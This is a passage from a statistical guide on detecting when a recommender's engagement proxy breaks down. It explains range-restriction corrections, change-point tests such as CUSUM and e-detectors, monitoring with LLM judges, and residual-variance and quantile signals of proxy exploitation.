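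A quadratic can't rise steeply and then stay flat. If most of the data lie on a steep early stretch, the best-fitting quadratic follows that stretch and then has to turn down, whatever the later data look like. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, found this problem in a study of 188 employees that had concluded that creativity peaks at moderate AI use. Over a third of the employees reported very little AI use, and fewer than a tenth reported the heaviest use. When Simonsohn left out the lowest users and refitted the quadratic, the downturn disappeared. A quadratic would likewise show a false decline for any proxy whose value levels off.

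Simonsohn instead proposes fitting one line to the low scores and another to the high scores, and reporting a reversal only if the slopes have opposite signs and are each statistically significant. According to the documentation for *twolines*, an R program that runs the test, the procedure first fits a smooth curve and finds its highest or lowest interior point. It then moves the breakpoint from there to shift data from the stronger line to the weaker one. In Simonsohn's simulations, this "Robin Hood" procedure, as he calls it, detected real reversals more often than the other breakpoints he tried.

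Unlike Hansen's lines, these two must be allowed to have different values at the breakpoint. Each line then estimates the average slope on its own side, even if the true relationship is curved. If the analyst forces the lines to meet, each one affects the other's slope, and false reversals can become very common.

The two-lines test does not detect a plateau. In the earlier model with an exponential discrepancy, where mean value levels off, the test would correctly show no reversal even though the proxy breaks down in the tail. To look for a plateau, an analyst needs the confidence interval for the top slope. An interval from −0.1 to 0.1 is good evidence of a plateau, but one from −0.5 to 0.9 is too wide to distinguish a plateau from a rise or a fall.

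Flexible curves, such as splines (short curved pieces joined smoothly), help show the shape of the data. Simonsohn advises against using them as tests, because the analyst has to choose how much to smooth, and one choice may produce a downturn that another removes. A monotone fit avoids that choice by finding the best curve that never falls. This makes sense when there is good reason to believe that value never declines as the score rises, but it cannot show a reversal. The fit is also least reliable at the very top, where it tends to overestimate value because there are no higher-scoring points to pull the estimate down.

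### Bends that come from the labels and the cases

#### A ceiling on the value scale

A survey with a highest possible answer can flatten the curve even when the true relationship is a straight line. Suppose the recommender's survey records every value above 1.5 as 1.5. Only 7% of all items reach this ceiling, but they are concentrated at high scores. The measured slope at any score is the true slope multiplied by the share of items at that score that are below the ceiling. A true slope of 0.7 everywhere is therefore measured as 0.61 at a score of 1, 0.39 at a score of 2 and 0.14 at a score of 3.

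About 35% of the items in the top tenth would receive the maximum rating, so the operators should check that share first. They can then add higher answers to the scale, or ask users which of two good items they prefer. For labels already collected, a censored regression treats the top answer as "at least 1.5" instead of exactly 1.5. A ceiling also tends to reduce the scatter of ratings at the top, so low scatter there is a warning sign.

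#### Label noise that grows with the score

People may agree about ordinary items and disagree strongly about the provocative ones that get the highest engagement scores. If the recommender's labels have no error in the lower nine tenths and an error variance of 1 in the top tenth, the correlation in the top tenth falls from 0.37 to 0.23. The estimated slope is still 0.7 on average, but an ordinary regression will overstate its precision.

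Suppose the operators collect 800 labels below the top tenth and 200 within it, then estimate one noise level for the whole sample. They would estimate the top slope's standard error at about 0.14 when the correct figure is 0.21, and their 5% test would report a change about 18% of the time when nothing had changed. Simonsohn's two-lines test had the same fault at first. A reader, Yair Heller, sent him an example in which the test's false alarm rate was about 20%.

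The remedy is robust standard errors, which do not assume that the noise is equal everywhere. In *Heterofriendly*, Simonsohn (2026) explains that noise at either end of the range can tilt a fitted line, while noise in the middle hardly moves it. Robust standard errors therefore give more weight to the residuals that affect the slope most. They have almost no downside when the noise is even. In Simonsohn's simulations of that case with 100 observations, ordinary standard errors were only 0.06% smaller on average.

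#### Labels from selected or complaining users

Suppose that 70% of users like ordinary items, which score 1, and 85% like top items, which score 2. The operators survey random users about the ordinary items but rely on a feedback button for the top ones. Half of the dissatisfied users press the button, compared with a tenth of the satisfied ones. Only 53% of the button responses are therefore positive, and satisfaction appears to fall from 70% to 53% when it actually rises to 85%.

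If the operators know these response rates, they can weight each response by one over its probability of being collected. Each satisfied response then counts ten times and each dissatisfied response twice, which restores the correct figure of 85%. Weighting cannot correct for users who never respond, so a small random survey at every score is safer.

Selective labels can also make a proxy look too good. *Inverse propensity weighting for evaluating employee assessments* describes a hiring scenario in which an assessment correlates with performance at 0.780 among existing staff but only at 0.491 among all candidates. The assessment does not predict performance in a group of poorly qualified candidates, who are a majority of the applicants but a minority of the staff.

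Choosing cases by their value is worse than choosing them by their score. When Dunbar and Linn kept the top half of their simulated cases by performance instead of test score, the correlation fell and the slope flattened too. The same would happen if moderators removed the recommender's worst items before anyone labelled them.

#### A different mix of cases at the top

A relationship can hold within every kind of item but disappear or reverse when the kinds are pooled, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose the recommender offers tutorials and outrage clips. Tutorials with a score of 1 are worth 0.7 on average, and within each kind, average value rises by 0.7 per point of score, but outrage clips are worth 1.5 less than tutorials with the same score. If outrage clips make up 10% of items at a score of 1 and 60% at a score of 2, the average value across all items falls from 0.55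 to 0.50 as the score rises.

Fitting a separate line for each kind of item, or giving the kinds the same weights at every score, reveals the steady slope of 0.7. But the bend in the pooled curve may still be a real problem. If the labelled items have the same mix as those on display, users do get less value at a score of 2, which is by definition a tail breakdown. It is an artefact only if the labelled sample contains too many outrage clips at the top. Either way, the separate lines show that capping the score is the wrong fix. The operators could keep ranking tutorials by score and subtract 1.5 points of expected value from outrage clips.

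#### Selection on a second variable

Systems rarely select on a single proxy. The recommender might rank items by a final score that combines predicted engagement with a publisher rating. Suppose the final score has a correlation of 0.9 with predicted engagement and 0.7 with value. Among the top tenth of items by final score, the slope of value on predicted engagement is 0.54, compared with 0.7 among all items, although no relationship has changed.

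The slope flattens because an item with modest predicted engagement can reach the top tenth only if its other qualities are good, and those qualities also make it more valuable. Items with high predicted engagement can get there without them. Dunbar and Linn simulated a similar case and found that the slope flattened and the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.414, even though the selection variable correlated 0.90 with the test.

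The operators can avoid this by fitting value against both predicted engagement and the final score, if the relationships are linear. They can also reserve a small share of displays for randomly chosen items.

### Thorndike's correction

Employers and universities usually have performance records only for the people they accepted, so they have long had to estimate how well a test would predict performance among all applicants. The standard correction goes back to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1903, and the psychologist Robert Thorndike set it out for personnel selection in 1949. If r is the correlation among those selected, s is the standard deviation of their test scores and S is the standard deviation among all applicants, the estimated correlation R for all applicants is

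R = r × (S/s) / √(1 − r² + r² × S²/s²)

This reverses the formula for the correlation inside a slice. In the recommender's top tenth, S/s is 2.43, so a correlation of 0.37 converts back to 0.70. Dunbar and Linn corrected the correlation of 0.398 in their selected half to 0.577, close to the true 0.60.

The formula assumes that selection used the test score alone. When Dunbar and Linn selected on a third variable, the simple formula gave only 0.540, while one that includes the third variable gave 0.590. Analysts often don't know the full basis for selection, so they may not know which variable to include. Le and Schmidt (2006), in *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, describe selection on another variable as the most common kind of range restriction. In their simulations, the simple formula was less accurate than a procedure designed for that case.

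Analysts can also overcorrect for range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) that earlier reviews did so systematically. They conclude that selection procedures remain useful but predict job performance considerably less well than researchers had thought.

Without correction for selection, a comparison of two proxies can favour the worse one. In an example from Dunbar and Linn, one predictor has a correlation of 0.50 with performance and another has 0.45. Among the top 5% on the better predictor, its correlation falls to 0.21, while the other's falls only to 0.30. A team that tests a new proxy on items chosen by the old one gives the new proxy the same unfair advantage.

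The formula also assumes that mean value is a linear function of the score, with equal scatter at every score. Gross and Fleischman (1983), in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, tested it on six sets of scores from 913 schoolchildren, all of which broke these assumptions. When selection also depended on a second test, errors reached 37% even with 70% of the children selected. Correcting was usually better than not correcting. But in a data set where the slope steepened and the scatter shrank at high scores, the correction overshot so far that the uncorrected correlation was nearly always more accurate.

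Gross and Fleischman show that the correction is exact when the slope divided by the residual standard deviation is the same in the selected group as in the whole population. The corrected correlation can therefore stay the same even when the relationship in the selected group has changed. If both the slope and the residual standard deviation in the recommender's top tenth were half their usual size, the formula would still give 0.70.

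Suppose the slope halves above a score of 1.28 and nothing else changes. The correlation in the top tenth would be 0.20. From that, the formula would estimate a correlation of 0.44 over all items, when the true figure would be 0.68. A team with labels only for its top items would conclude that the proxy is poor everywhere, although it works as well as before for the other 90% of items. A team that monitored only the overall correlation would probably miss the change, because that correlation would fall only from 0.70 to 0.68.

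## Locating a break in time

One unusual monthly estimate is weak evidence of a break. Suppose the recommender's operators label 200 items a month from the top tenth of scores, where the intact proxy has a correlation of 0.37 with value. If the proxy stays intact, 95% of their monthly estimates will fall between about 0.24 and 0.48. Over 24 months, the chance that at least one estimate falls outside that range is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%.

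The range uses a formula from the statistician Ronald Fisher, which converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). Estimates of r vary less when the true correlation is near 1 or −1, but z has a nearly normal distribution with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation is.

1. A correlation of 0.37 becomes z = 0.388.
2. With 200 labels, the standard error is 1/√197, or 0.071, so 95% of estimates of z lie within 1.96 × 0.071 = 0.140 of the true figure.
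3. The limits are therefore 0.249 and 0.528, which convert back to correlations of 0.24 and 0.48.

Fisher's formula assumes normal data. Scores in a top slice are skewed, which makes the true range about 4% wider.

Many dashboards instead plot a rolling correlation, recalculated each month from, say, the last six months of labels. Successive estimates then share five sixths of their data, so one odd month affects the line for half a year and chance variation can look like a trend. Adams, Füss and Glück (2016), in *Are Correlations Constant?*, calculated how much such estimates vary when the true correlation ρ is constant. The typical swing is proportional to 1 − ρ², so weak correlations look the least stable. For the same number of labels, the recommender's correlation in the top tenth swings about 1.7 times as much as its correlation of 0.7 over all items. Someone who plots both could easily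 mistake this difference for a sign that the proxy is becoming erratic at the top.

### Adding up small shortfalls

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can pick up a lasting decline that is too small to stand out in any one month. For the recommender, it works like this:

1. Convert the month's correlation to z, subtract it from 0.388 and divide by 0.071. This gives the month's shortfall in standard errors.
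2. Subtract an allowance of 0.5, so that ordinary months tend to pull the total down.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it goes negative. Otherwise a run of good months could hide a later decline.
4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold, here 3.

Suppose the correlations in five successive months are 0.33, 0.29, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.25. All five are inside the 95% range, but the running totals after each month are 0.14, 0.90, 0.72, 1.79 and 3.16, and the last one sets off the alarm.

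If nothing changes, this rule gives a false alarm about once every 118 months. If the correlation falls to 0.31, a drop of one standard error, the rule takes about 6.4 months on average to detect it. A rule that tests each month separately and has the same false alarm rate would take about 12 months. For a drop to 0.20, which a halved slope would cause, both rules take about two months.

Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 increases the average time between false alarms to about 336 months and the average delay in detecting the smaller drop to 8.4 months. Every monitoring method involves this trade-off. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) note in *E-detectors* that CUSUM achieves the shortest worst-case delay for a given average time to a false alarm if the analyst knows the distribution of the data before and after the change.

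In practice, the analyst has to estimate the baseline. Six months of labels might easily give a baseline of 0.39 when the true correlation is 0.37. The correlation in every later month would then seem slightly weak, and false alarms would come about every 30 months instead of every 118.

### Testing a finished record

CUSUM monitoring needs a baseline from before the change. An analyst who has two years of labels and no idea when the proxy was last healthy can use a retrospective test instead. Wied, Krämer and Dehling (2012), in *Testing for a Change in Correlation at an Unknown Point in Time*, compare the correlation in the early part of a record with the correlation in the whole record. For T pairs of observations, the steps are:

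1. Calculate the correlation over the first j pairs, for every j from 2 to T.
2. Take its distance from the correlation over all T pairs, and multiply by j/√T. This weight reduces the influence of the early estimates, which rest on few observations.
3. Find the largest weighted distance and rescale it to allow for the variability of the data and any dependence between successive observations.
4. Report a change at the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.358.

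For daily returns on the S&P 500 and German DAX share indices from 2003 to 2009, the statistic was 2.593. The weighted distance peaked just after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008.

The test needs a lot of data. When Wied and colleagues simulated a correlation that rose from 0.5 to 0.7 halfway through the record, the test detected the change 31% of the time with 200 observations and 83% of the time with 1,000. If the correlation rose to 0.7 for only the middle half of the record and then returned to 0.5, the test detected the change just 42% of the time with 1,000 observations. Their simulated data had heavier tails than a normal distribution, so scores closer to normal would need fewer labels. In small samples, strong correlations also cause too many false alarms. With 200 independent observations and a constant correlation of 0.9, the nominal 5% test detected a change 14% of the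 time.

The theory also requires finite fourth moments, which means extreme values must be fairly rare. The power-law discrepancy with β = 4 in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model violates this condition, so the test's critical value would not be reliable for a proxy with that discrepancy.

#### Several breaks

Galeano and Wied (2012), in *Multiple break detection in the correlation structure of random variables*, extend the test to records with more than one change. They run it on the whole record and, if it detects a change, split the record at the date where the weighted distance peaks. They repeat this on each part until they find no more changes. Finally, they retest each date using only the data between its neighbours and drop any date that is no longer significant. Because each round adds more tests, they tighten the significance level from 5% to about 2.5% after one detected change and 1.7%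 after two.

Adams and colleagues used this procedure on the British FTSE 100 and Dutch AEX share indices. They found a break in January 2008 on the first pass and another in August 2001 on the second, and both survived the retest. Across 780 pairs of assets from 2000 to 2014, they found exactly one break in 420 pairs and none in about a quarter. They argue that correlations are mostly constant between breaks, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because the test often misses moderate changes and so can't rule them out.

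#### Changes large enough to matter

With enough data, any of these tests will detect a trivial change. Suppose the operators use an easily collected measure of value, such as whether a user returns within a month, and have 500,000 cases on each side of a certain date. A drop in correlation from 0.370 to 0.365 would then be nearly three standard errors, but too small to justify changing the ranking.

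Dette, Wu and Zhou (2018), in *Change Point Analysis of Correlation in Non-stationary Time Series*, instead test whether the change is larger than an amount δ that the analyst chooses in advance. For the recommender, δ could be the smallest drop that would make the operators change the ranking. Their test also allows the mean and variance to drift over time, and the variance to jump at a different date from the correlation. As a result, no standard table of critical values applies, so they obtain the values by a bootstrap. They developed the method for the correlation between successive values of one series, but say it extends without difficulty to the correlation between two series.

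| Method | Means and variances | Dependence over time | Change it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly CUSUM on z | Roughly normal data and a known baseline correlation | None | A lasting fall |
| Wied and colleagues | Nearly constant, or limited variance changes in proportion | Allowed if it fades | Any change in correlation |
| Galeano and Wied | Constant | Allowed if it fades | One or more sudden steps |
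| Dette and colleagues | May drift smoothly; the variance may also jump once | Allowed if it fades quickly | Any step, or a step larger than δ |

### Checking every month

A retrospective test has its stated error rate only if the analyst runs it once. Suppose the operators use an ordinary 5% test to compare the running average of all their ratings with a known baseline after each of 20 months. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 25%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated the same mistake with confidence limits designed to fail 10% of the time. The limits failed at that rate at any single sample size, but with continual checking the false alarm rate soon exceeded 10%. Splitting the permitted error among all the checks fixes this, but makes the test less able to detect a real change because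 it ignores how much the successive tests overlap.

Podkopaev and Ramdas track a model's average loss with a confidence limit that holds at all times at once. The loss can be any bounded measure of harm. For the recommender, it could be the share of top items that users rate as a waste of time.

1. Calculate an upper limit on the loss from labels collected before deployment.
2. Choose a tolerance, meaning the increase in loss that is acceptable.
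3. After each new label or batch of labels, calculate a lower limit on the loss since deployment. With high probability, the true loss never falls below this limit, however often anyone looks.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit from step 1 plus the tolerance.

The procedure keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, such as 5%, however the loss drifts. It also ignores harmless shifts. When Podkopaev and Ramdas fed distorted images of handwritten digits to a classifier, only the distortion that moved the digits sideways or up and down consistently caused an alarm, though to a human eye it was arguably the mildest.

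The safeguards make the test cautious. In one simulation, 1,000 labels from before deployment gave a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, so with a tolerance of 5 points, the lower limit had to exceed the original loss by about 7.5 points.

If the distribution drifts, the test tracks the average loss since deployment, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. Suppose 20% of users are dissatisfied for the first 12 months and 35% after that, and the tolerance is 5 points. Even with unlimited labels, the average since deployment passes 25% only after six more months. One solution is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any of them does. This guarantee is weaker because it limits only how often false alarms occur on average, and one will eventually occur.

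#### Betting against "no change"

The e-detectors of Shin and colleagues give the same kind of guarantee without assuming a normal distribution or independent observations. They work like a series of bets. A gambler stakes one unit on each new observation, betting that the average has moved by then, and reinvests the winnings. While nothing has changed, the odds are fair or unfavourable, so after n observations the expected total of all the bets is at most n. The gambler raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/α. Since the expected total can't exceed the expected number of observations, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/α observations.

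The guarantee is measured in observations, and with α = 0.001 it is 1,000 observations, which is only five months of labels for the recommender. To limit false alarms to one every ten years, the operators would need α = 1/24,000.

Shin and colleagues tested the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' point margins in basketball games, with a guarantee that, if nothing changed, a false alarm would take at least 1,000 games on average. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average margin was at most −1 before the change. The method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season.

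The right bet depends on the size of the change, which nobody knows in advance. *E-detectors* therefore spreads the stake over several bets, each suited to a different size. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, describes how the number of bets needed depends on the alarm threshold and the gap between the distributions before and after the change. Larger changes are quicker to find. For a method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected detection delay falls as the increase in loss grows.

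#### Combining a few labels with a judge

A shortage of labels is often the main constraint, and a language model acting as judge can supply cheap substitutes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the judge on a large unlabelled sample and corrects its bias with a small labelled one. Suppose the judge predicts that users will dislike 30% of 10,000 unlabelled items. On another 200 items with user labels, it predicts 34%, but users dislike 28%. The judge overestimates by 6 points, so the corrected estimate for the large sample is 24%.

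The correction works on average, however poor the judge is, if the labelled items are a random sample. If the judge agrees with users on 90% of the labelled items in this example, the standard error drops from 3.2 points with the labels alone to about 2.2. A poor judge can make the estimate noisier than the labels alone, so Zhang and colleagues adjust the judge's weight using only past data, and their limit on false alarms still holds. Methods that use no labels have to assume that the deployed model is well calibrated, and that assumption is in doubt when a proxy may have broken.

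All these methods track average loss, which can rise even if the relationship between proxy and value hasn't changed, for example because the system now shows lower-scoring items. Sequential monitoring of the relationship itself has to track a different quantity.

### When the proxy's variance moves

A change in the proxy's variance changes its correlation with value even if the relationship between the two stays fixed. The formula for the correlation inside a slice also applies to a month, with s as the variance of that month's scores.

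The economists Kristin Forbes and Roberto Rigobon used this effect to question claims of financial "contagion", in which share prices in different countries seem to become more closely linked during a crisis. Loretan and English extended the argument to bonds and currencies in *Evaluating “correlation breakdowns” during periods of market volatility*. They simulated quarters of 60 trading days for two series with a constant correlation of 0.5, then sorted the quarters by the variance of the first series.

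| Variance compared with its true value | Median correlation | Range of the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.17 to 0.53 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| 1.7 to 1.9 | 0.61 | 0.48 to 0.72 |

Loretan and English then looked at real returns from the 1990s. The correlation between British and German share prices was unusually high in the turbulent autumn of 1998, but about as high as an unchanged relationship would predict at that level of volatility. Only 3 of 34 quarters fell outside the 90% range they obtained by resampling the data. The fit was worse for exchange rates. In three of the quarters after the Mexican crisis of December 1994, their correlations were well above the range, and Loretan and English accept that the relationship may really have changed for a time.

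The formula assumes that the scatter around the line does not change. In turbulent markets the scatter often grows too, which offsets part of the rise in correlation. The breaks that Adams and colleagues found in 2007 and 2008 are hard to interpret because the test they used assumes that variances stay nearly constant or move in proportion. Those breaks cluster around a financial crisis, when variances rose sharply.

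The opposite can also happen. For 2004 and 2005, Wied and colleagues found no sign of a change in the correlation between the S&P 500 and the DAX, but a joint test of the variances and covariance clearly rejected constancy. Dette, Wu and Zhou (2015), in *Change point analysis of second order characteristics in non-stationary time series*, an earlier version of their 2018 paper, include a separate test for the variance. An analyst could apply this test to the proxy scores before interpreting a break in correlation.

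#### Slope and residuals

Suppose the recommender's operators stop showing the highest-scoring items, which halves the variance of scores in their labelled sample. The correlation drops from 0.37 to 0.27, and the CUSUM would raise an alarm within about four months on average. A correlation test would correctly detect the change in correlation, but users would rate an item with any given score just as before.

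The operators can avoid this by tracking the line itself. Each month they fit value against score and record the slope, the scatter around the fitted line, and the average distance of the ratings from the old line. Here is how four changes would appear in the top tenth:

| Change | Correlation | Slope | Average distance from the old line | Variance around the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.51 |
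| Variance of scores halves | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Labels become noisier | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.01 |
| All ratings fall by 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.51 |
| Slope halves above 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.17 | 0.51 |

The correlation hardly distinguishes a narrower range of scores from noisier labels, and it misses a uniform fall in ratings completely.

The same approach suits sequential methods. If the relationship hasn't changed, the difference between a rating and the old line's prediction averages zero at every score. That difference multiplied by how far the score lies from a fixed point also averages zero. An e-detector can track both quantities as long as scores and ratings have upper and lower limits. A change in the spread of scores will not trigger it.

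The slope can still give false signals. Its standard error rises from 0.12 to 0.17 when the variance of scores halves, so it varies more from month to month. If the true relationship is curved, the average slope depends on which scores the system shows. If a logging fault adds random error to the recorded scores, the slope falls because a high score is then more often a mistake. The fault does break the relationship between recorded score and value, but the remedy is to repair the log.

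### Delays, seasons and changed instruments

#### Late labels

Some outcomes take weeks to arrive, and the early ones may not be typical. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, but only 30% of them answer the survey within a week, compared with 60% of dissatisfied users. After a week, satisfaction appears to be 67%. It rises to 80% once everyone has answered, but by then a newer month shows the same false drop.

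The operators can compare months at the same age, for example by using only answers that arrive within 14 days. They should also date each label by when the user saw the item. Otherwise, a backlog of old answers can look like a change in the current month. The sequential methods can process labels that arrive late, but they can't correct for unrepresentative early ones. Delay also limits how soon a test can detect a break. If value means a user is still subscribed after 90 days, no test can use a completed outcome until 90 days have passed.

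#### Seasons

People may click on the same things in December as in June but enjoy them differently. The usual solution is to compare each month with the same month a year earlier. This comparison is noisier because both estimates contain error. If last December's correlation was 0.37, this December's could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.53 by chance. Two years of labels are also too few to tell whether last December was typical.

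#### Launches, surveys and logs

A product launch can change both what a proxy measures and the mix of cases it covers. If a platform introduces autoplay, minutes watched will go up for every item, including those that people have stopped paying attention to, so a score based on minutes no longer means what it did. A launch may also bring in new users and new kinds of item, and the new mix can bend or shift the pooled relationship between proxy and value even if the relationship within each group stays the same.

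If the survey's wording has to change, the operators should use both wordings for a while and assign them to users at random. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, about 63 answers per wording give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. Similarly, if engineers change what counts as a view in the logs, they can calculate the scores both ways for the same week of traffic.

When the change has already happened, operators can survey new users about a fixed set of old items whose ratings they already know. If the new ratings are lower, the cause is more likely to be the survey or the users than the quality of what the system now selects. This check is less useful for news and other items that go stale.

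#### Many metrics

Teams usually watch more than one correlation. If a team tracks 20 independent metrics, each with a CUSUM that gives a false alarm every 118 months, it will get a false alarm about every six months. To restore the overall rate to one every 118 months, the team would have to raise every threshold from 3 to about 5.9, which would double the average delay in detecting a drop of one standard error to about 12 months. It may be better to name one or two primary metrics in advance and treat an alarm from any other as a reason to collect fresh labels.

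### How much a date can tell

Even when a break is real, its estimated date can be far off. For a single step in the middle of a long record, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 11/d² months either side of the estimate, where d is the size of the step in monthly standard errors. If the recommender's slope halves and its correlation falls to 0.20, d is 2.6 and the interval is about two months either way. If the correlation falls only to 0.31, d is 1 and the interval is 11 months either way, which on most platforms would include many launches and ranking changes. Galeano and Wied prove that when the steps get smaller as the record gets longer, the estimated date stays random no matter how many observations there are.

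Even a precise date would not show that optimisation caused the break, because the tests use only pairs of scores and values, not information about what the system was doing. We can easily explain the Cavaliers' break because we know that LeBron James rejoined the team in 2014, but the test would have given the same result if a change of coach had caused it. Similarly, a break in the recommender a month after stricter ranking began could equally be due to a new survey supplier, and finding the mechanism takes other evidence.

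Conversely, optimisation can lower the correlation without a break at any particular date. In the earlier example with an exponential discrepancy, average value is flat above a score of 1. Suppose the share of displayed items scoring above 1 rises evenly from 20% to 90% over two years. The correlation falls from 0.82 to only 0.76 in the first year, then to 0.44 in the second. A test for a sudden step would probably place one in the second year, even though the share rose at the same rate throughout.

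Galeano and Wied's procedure might divide a gradual decline in correlation into several steps. They warn that if it finds many changes relative to the sample size, a series of constant levels may describe the data poorly. More labels would not help to date the break, because a gradual decline has no single break date.

A better check is to compare items with the same score at different times. In this example, items scoring 2 have the same distribution of value in the first and last months, so there has been no break in time. This comparison needs labels for high-scoring items from the early months. The system displayed few such items then, so the operators have to collect the labels before they have any reason to suspect a break.

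## What a widening spread of outcomes shows

A proxy can stop working for a few top-scoring cases while still working for the rest. Suppose some publishers learn which thumbnails raise predicted engagement, and their items come to make up 10% of the recommender's top slice. At any given score, these items are worth 2 points less than the others, or two standard deviations of value. The top slice is now a mixture of these items and others whose scores still reflect their value.

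If 10% of cases at each score lose 2 units of value, the average value at each score falls by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, but the residual variance rises from 0.51 to 0.87. In general, if a share p of cases lose an amount d, the average falls by pd and the residual variance rises by p(1 − p)d². Because the loss is squared, a few very bad cases affect the variance more than the average.

| Share of top items exploiting the proxy | Change in average value | Residual variance |
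|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.51 |
| 5% | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| 10% | −0.20 | 0.87 |
| 25% | −0.50 | 1.26 |
| 50% | −1.00 | 1.51 |
| 90% | −1.80 | 0.87 |
| 100% | −2.00 | 0.51 |

The average and the variance both start to change with the first exploiting item, so the wider spread doesn't precede the loss of value, though it may be easier to detect. When few items exploit the proxy, the wider spread is easier to detect if each item loses more than about 1.4 residual standard deviations, which is a loss of 1.0 in the recommender. If 40% of items lost 0.5 each, the average would also fall by 0.2, but the variance would rise only to 0.57, and detecting that rise would take about 1,200 labels.

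### How many labels each signal needs

Suppose the operators have enough old labels to know the original line and its residual variance. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the calculation is:

1. The average of n residuals has a standard error of √(0.51/n) before the change and √(0.87/n) after it. Detecting a fall of 0.2 takes about 120 labels.
2. An estimated variance has a standard error of about σ² × √((κ − 1)/n). Here σ² is the true variance and κ (the kurtosis) measures how much of the spread comes from extreme values. A normal distribution has a κ of 3.
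3. The exploiting items give the mixture a long lower tail and a κ of about 3.9. Detecting the rise from 0.51 to 0.87 therefore takes about 60 labels, compared with about 50 if the mixture were normal.

The variance test's advantage depends on the ordinary residuals being normal. If their κ were 6, the test would raise a false alarm about a fifth of the time. A safer test compares the average absolute distance from the median. Another counts the items below the old 5% line, which only 5% of items fell below when the proxy was intact.

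| Signal | Labels needed, old relationship known | Labels needed in each of two periods, old relationship estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 120 | 270 |
| Variance, assuming normal residuals | 60 | 120 |
| Average absolute distance | 100 | 230 |
| Share below the old 5% line | 95 | 190 |

Of 95 labeled items, about 5 would fall below the old line if the proxy were intact, and about 13 would under the mixture. The count test flags a change when 10 or more fall below it.

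### The lower tail and the search for clusters

Quantile regression shows which side of the distribution has moved. It can estimate the line that 5% of items fall below, rather than the average value at each score, by penalising a point below the line 19 times as heavily as a point the same distance above it. Reversing the weights gives the line that 5% of items exceed.

| Change in the top slice | Average | Residual variance | Lower 5% line | Upper 5% line |
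|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of items lose 2 | −0.20 | 0.87 | −0.86 | −0.04 |
| Labels become noisier | 0 | 0.87 | −0.36 | +0.36 |
| Half of users rate 0.6 higher, half 0.6 lower | 0 | 0.87 | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| Every item loses 0.2 | −0.20 | 0.51 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Average falls by 0.2 and items become more alike | −0.20 | 0.26 | +0.14 | −0.54 |

The first three rows all have a variance of 0.87, but only exploitation moves the lower line much further than the upper one. With 200 labels, the lower line's standard error is about 0.11 if nothing has changed and 0.24 in the mixture, so a shift of 0.86 would be clearly distinguishable from sampling noise.

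Analysts who also look for two humps in a histogram of the residuals would find only one in this example, with a long slope on its lower side. A second hump appears only when exploiting items make up more than about 27% of the slice or lose more than about 2.4 points each.

A better check is to fit one normal curve, then a mixture of two, and compare the fits. The usual reference distribution doesn't apply, so the analyst must simulate data from the single curve and refit both models each time, much as Hansen did when testing for a bend. But two curves will also fit a single skewed group better than one curve does, and survey answers on a five-point scale form clumps anyway. The comparison is more convincing if the second cluster is missing from older labels or lower scores. Even then, the analyst needs evidence about the mechanism to learn what the low-value items have in common.

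### Other reasons for the spread to change

#### Few labels at the top

A small sample makes the variance estimate noisier but doesn't raise it on average. With 20 labels from an intact top slice, 95% of estimates fall between 0.24 and 0.88, which includes the mixture's 0.87. With 200 labels, the range is 0.41 to 0.61. A chart that shows only the estimates will therefore look most erratic in the highest slices, which have the fewest samples.

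#### Spread that grows with the score

Many quantities vary more when they are larger. In the earlier model with an exponential discrepancy averaging 0.2, the residual variance roughly doubles, from 0.016 at a score of 0.5 to 0.033 at any score of 1 or more, although nobody is exploiting the proxy and the relationship hasn't changed. The operators should therefore compare items with the same scores in different periods, and use differences between score slices only to describe the shape of the relationship.

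#### New users

A service that expands abroad may gain users whose tastes differ from existing users' tastes. As the table shows, this can raise the variance to 0.87 without lowering the average value. The new users will usually widen the spread at ordinary scores too, whereas exploitation should be concentrated where the proxy rewards it. Estimating the variance separately for old and new users is a more direct check.

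#### Worse labels

If raters become careless, their noise adds to the residual variance. The operators can separate this noise from real variation by having two people rate each item independently, then multiplying the two residuals and averaging the products. Independent rating errors cancel on average, leaving only the variance of value. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses the same idea to separate the errors of language-model judges from the errors of the quality measure used to check them.

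If each rating has an error variance of 1, detecting the rise from 0.51 to 0.87 this way takes about 190 items with two ratings each. The method fails if both raters make the same mistakes.

#### A window that includes the break

Suppose every rating falls by 1 halfway through a six-month window. Fitting a single line to the whole window gives a residual variance of 0.51 + 0.25 = 0.76, although the spread within each month hasn't changed. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* describes the same problem in studies of sudden changes in patients, where the change itself raises the variance and researchers may mistake this for an early warning. Removing a gradual trend doesn't fully solve the problem. The operators should instead fit a separate average for each month before measuring the spread.

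#### Uniform failure

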